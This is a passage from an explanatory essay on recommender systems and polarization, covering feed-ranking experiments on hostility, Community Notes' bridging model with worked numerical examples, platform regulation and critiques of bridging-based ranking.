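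They may be right, but the argument only shows that a larger benefit is possible, and so is a larger harm. If platforms had to show everyone posts from both sides, activists might compete to write the post that most enrages the other side.

Better evidence would require different study designs. A platform could give new users different feeds from their first day and track them for several years, so that accounts followed before the study would not affect the results. To capture effects that spread between people, it could change the feed for whole towns, so that friends, local journalists and local politicians all used the same version. Researchers could then compare what people in those towns post and believe.

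Such an experiment would need to be very large. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations reliably takes about 17,000 people in each group if researchers assign people one by one. Assigning whole towns takes more people, because residents of the same town resemble each other and each extra resident adds less information. If 1% of the variation in hostility lies between towns, and researchers survey 1,000 people in each, they need about 190 towns per group. If the full effect were 0.1 standard deviations, about 20 would be enough. Liu and colleagues think they were already close to the limit of how many people researchers can recruit for experiments as demanding as theirs, so a larger one would probably require a platform's cooperation or a regulator's order.

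### What the law asks of platforms

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for this evidence. Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including media pluralism, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require providers to let users turn off personalised recommendations, and encourage them to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. In November 2024, Chinese regulators announced a campaign that told platforms to prevent "information cocoons", a term close in meaning to filter bubbles, and to make their recommendations more varied. None of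 these texts sets a measurable standard or specifies whose diversity counts, which categories to use or how much is enough. A platform could satisfy Article 38 by showing everyone the same list of the most popular posts. If the results from X apply elsewhere, people who switch to an unprofiled feed may also keep many of the accounts that the profiled one led them to follow.

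## Can recommendations give people more in common?

The experiments in the previous section tested whether more varied news changes the people who receive it, but not whether it gives them more in common. Four neighbours could each get a balanced, well-chosen feed and still share no story, film or song they could talk about. A recommender can therefore fail the public by showing people too few of the same things, as well as by showing each person too narrow a range.

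### Why public broadcasters address everyone

Ferraro and colleagues want recommenders to adopt two aims of public broadcasters, reaching everyone and carrying a wide range of culture. They argue that a multicultural society needs both because people have a claim to see their own culture represented with dignity and to have others see it too.

Suppose a film service recommends Black British films only to viewers who already watch them. Those viewers are satisfied, and nobody else would have picked the films anyway. Ferraro and colleagues quote the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience. The service fails by that standard, and more accurate personalisation would not help. They also draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that a compassionate citizenry depends on varied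 culture that engages people's emotions.

This argument comes from political theory. Ferraro and colleagues tested how well algorithms expose a population to chosen kinds of work, but they did not test whether that exposure makes anyone more compassionate.

One objection is that somebody must choose what everyone should encounter. Ferraro and colleagues would give this job to editors, who would draw on "value communities", people who share a cultural interest and know it well. An editor promoting jazz would listen to musicians and devoted fans, who will disagree with each other, and would revise the choices as opinion changed. The researchers prefer this to using statistics to find neglected categories, because a neglected category may not be worth promoting.

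That makes the choice better informed, but not obviously more legitimate, because jazz fans don't represent the whole public and viewers can't vote an editor out. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that even public broadcasters are imperfectly independent of the state, and a private platform has no public charter. But an engagement-based recommender also reflects somebody's choice, because engineers decided what it should maximise.

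### Letting people who disagree choose

Bridging-based ranking relies on users instead of editors. It promotes items that win approval from people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the aim as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. A post that pleases one party and angers the other may get many clicks from both, but it would rank low under bridging.

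The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which opened to the public in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) sets out the model that decides which notes the public sees. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = constant + rater effect + note effect + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint) + error

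The constant is the general level of ratings. The rater effect is high for people who call most notes helpful and low for people who rarely do. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers on a single scale, so their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note effect is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. X shows a note if its effect is at least 0.4.

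As with the film embeddings in the first section, training finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, without any labels for which side each rater is on. If two groups of raters keep disagreeing about the same notes, the groups end up at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The constant is 0.2, and all the raters are equally lenient, with a rater effect of 0. Raters on the left have a viewpoint of +1, and raters on the right have a viewpoint of −1. Eight people on the left and two on the right rate two notes.

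| | Note liked by the left | Note liked moderately by both |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the left (8 people) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating on the right (2 people) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten ratings | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint | +0.5 | 0 |
| Note effect | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Shown to the public? | No | Yes |

For the first note, the model reproduces the left's ratings as 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and the right's as 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. A simple average would rank this note ahead, but its effect is too low for it to be shown. If another 800 people on the left rated it helpful, its overall average would rise to almost 1, but its effect would stay at 0.3. In this example, the effect is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus the constant, so more helpful ratings from the left don't raise it, because the left's average is already 1.

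The real system is more cautious, because most notes get few ratings. In the data from the first trial, according to *Birdwatch* (2022), the average was ten per note. The model therefore pulls note effects towards zero, much as shrinkage pulls down the rating of a little-known film. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) gives the formula for when the other terms are known:

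note effect = (sum of what remains of each rating) ÷ (number of ratings + penalty)

If the penalty is 5, the second note's effect drops from 0.55 to 5.5 ÷ 15, or 0.37, and X would not show it yet. If twenty raters felt the same way, the effect would be 11 ÷ 25, or 0.44, and the note would appear.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends this method as neutral between viewpoints and as a way to move discretion from platforms to users. It also argues that approval from both sides of a divide is a sensible test for a correction, since fact-checkers have often struggled to persuade people who believed the original claim, and a note that those people also find helpful has a better chance of persuading them.

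*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the same model to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, with "agree" in place of "helpful". Peacebuilders are probably readier than most people to agree with the other side, so a statement that peacebuilders on both sides support might not have the support of other Israelis and Palestinians.

### Feeds with less hostility

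Community Notes adds text beneath a post, while other researchers have used related ideas to reorder whole feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of showing people fewer or more hostile posts. The journal *Science* published a later version in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds on X. A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

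Participants saw their usual feeds for three days before a week of treatment. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half of participants, who then saw 91% fewer of these posts than the control group. In a parallel experiment with different people, it added hostile posts that matched each participant's politics.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each result is close to what chance could produce, since the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and so almost reaches zero. But chance is a much less likely explanation for both results together, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions by about the same amount, as the researchers had predicted. Anger and sadness also changed while people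 scrolled, but not in the survey after the experiment.

The added posts that made people's feelings colder came from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues had reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, whatever its tone, and found no change in hostility. The tone of political posts may therefore matter more than which side they come from.

Stray and colleagues tested two feeds that ranked posts by tone, using Google software that scored posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One feed promoted posts with high scores, while the other also demoted insults and moral outrage. The feed with demotions reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, about as much as the added news described in the previous section. The other had no significant effect, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Both feeds have "bridging" in their names, although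 they rank posts by how they are written and not by who approves of them.

A third feed, "Diverse Approval", was closer to Community Notes. It replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both parties would like. The model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and its final score was the lower of the two. This feed had no significant effect on hostility. The researchers did not systematically check the model's predictions, so inaccurate predictions, rather than bridging itself, may explain the result.

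| Change to the feed | Participants, including controls | Effect on feelings | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 727 | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer | No significant change in the 2024 version |
| More hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 529 | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder | No significant change in the 2024 version |
| Five alternative feeds combined (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | Gap between ratings of the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Per day: 0.37 minutes less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit, 0.32 more on X |

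The figures for feelings are not quite comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings about the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between feelings about the two parties. The effect on use is also less certain than the table suggests. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

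Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't assume their current feeds are the best for business. The rise in time spent on X supports this. But "Diverse Approval", the feed most like Community Notes, reduced time spent there, so it may be the hardest one to persuade X to adopt.

Only 3,739 people completed the final survey in that experiment, although the people who dropped out did not differ noticeably between groups. Piccardi and colleagues don't know how long the effects they found lasted. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that a finding from one platform may not hold on another, or on the same platform a few years later.

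### Lower hostility is not common ground

People can become less hostile without having anything more in common. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each see ten posts, and the only two that both see are viral insults that the parties are arguing about. Their Jaccard index is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11. If the platform demotes the insults and shows each person posts from their own friends instead, both may feel calmer, but the index falls to 0.

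Something like this may have happened in an audit of Twitter. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* collected tweets from the feeds of 806 users in February 2023 and asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like those. Ranking by their answers would have reduced angry and hostile tweets, but might have reinforced echo chambers. One plausible reason is that people don't want to see attacks on their own side and have little interest in the other side's milder posts.

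The feeds that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap between the parties partly by making people feel less warmly towards their own. If a woman's rating of her own party falls from 70 to 69 degrees and her rating of the other rises from 30 to 30.5, the gap shrinks by 1.5 degrees, and most of that comes from the lower rating of her own party. Participants became slightly more inclined to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points out of 100, but neither empathy for the other party nor support for political violence changed significantly.

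The experiment's ten main outcomes did not include the overlap between people's feeds. "Diverse Approval" could have increased it, because the replacement posts came from one pool for all users. The size of the increase would depend on the size of the pool. If each person gets five posts at random from a pool of 100, two people will have at least one post in common 23% of the time. With a pool of ten, they almost always will.

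A feed can also affect how divided people think they are. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady in which 2,000 American partisans used one of three feeds on Bluesky for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third reduced the influence of extreme users by demoting people who post constantly and making toxic posts less likely to appear.

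The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users saw more hostility in their own party towards the other, and Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that they overestimated this hostility. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The third feed helped people judge more accurately what others find acceptable, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

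This is a modest kind of common ground, in which people who dislike abuse learn that most others do too, even if they have not read the same posts. But Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may differ on a more politically balanced platform.

### Blandness, minorities and sameness

Critics of bridging expect it to reward posts that nobody objects to. For example, a photograph of a kitten would rank above almost any proposal about immigration. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that systems built on language models may rank generic, insubstantial content above meaningful discussion. People could also game such a system, for example by posting sarcastic comments that the software misclassifies as curious.

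How serious this is depends on what the system compares. Community Notes is partly protected because a note has to be helpful about a particular post, and a pleasant but empty remark would not be. "Diverse Approval" considered only political and social posts, which excluded posts about kittens, but its method could still have favoured a senator's tribute to firefighters over a serious argument about their pensions.

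Protest is harder to accommodate in a ranking that rewards bridging content, because a campaign against an injustice that most people accept will annoy many of them, whichever party they support. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* acknowledges that such ranking can conflict with dissent, and recommends that platforms be open about the method and rank by several signals. Ovadya and Thorburn say the aim is to make room for productive conflict, not to end conflict. That describes the goal fairly, but a formula that counts only approval can't distinguish productive conflict from destructive conflict.

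A single scale of viewpoints can also hide a minority's views. Suppose 100 raters are split evenly between two sides, and two people on each side belong to a small religious group. A note misdescribes the group's faith, so the four members rate it 0, while everyone else gives it 0.8 on average. With the same constant as before and no penalty, the note's effect is 0.57, compared with 0.60 if the members had rated it like everyone else, so X would show it. Now suppose another note explains why a post insults the group. The members rate it 1, and the others give it 0.3 on average. Its effect is 0.13, so X would not show it.

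More dimensions might help, since the model could then capture this group's frequent disagreement with both parties. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one dimension to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in sparse data for real divisions) and expects to add more as data accumulate. Each additional divide a note had to bridge would also make it harder for any note to appear.

The editors whom Ferraro and colleagues want could promote work that most people have never come across. Bridging can't do this, because it finds what the main groups already approve of. A platform could use both, but it would then have to decide who appoints the editors.

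The last objection is that bridging makes feeds more alike. If two people see ten different posts each, and a platform replaces three in each feed with the same three bridging posts, their Jaccard index rises from 0 to 0.18. If the platform does this for a million people, those three posts get 30% of everyone's attention, so aggregate diversity falls sharply. Anyone who wants common ground has to accept some loss of diversity, but the loss is smaller if the shared posts fill only a few places and change every day.

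Content could become more alike if creators adapt. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, producers who try to please every audience at once can all end up making the same compromise genre. Stray and colleagues hope that if rankings favored kinder posts, politicians and journalists would become more constructive, but they might instead all learn to write the same inoffensive post.
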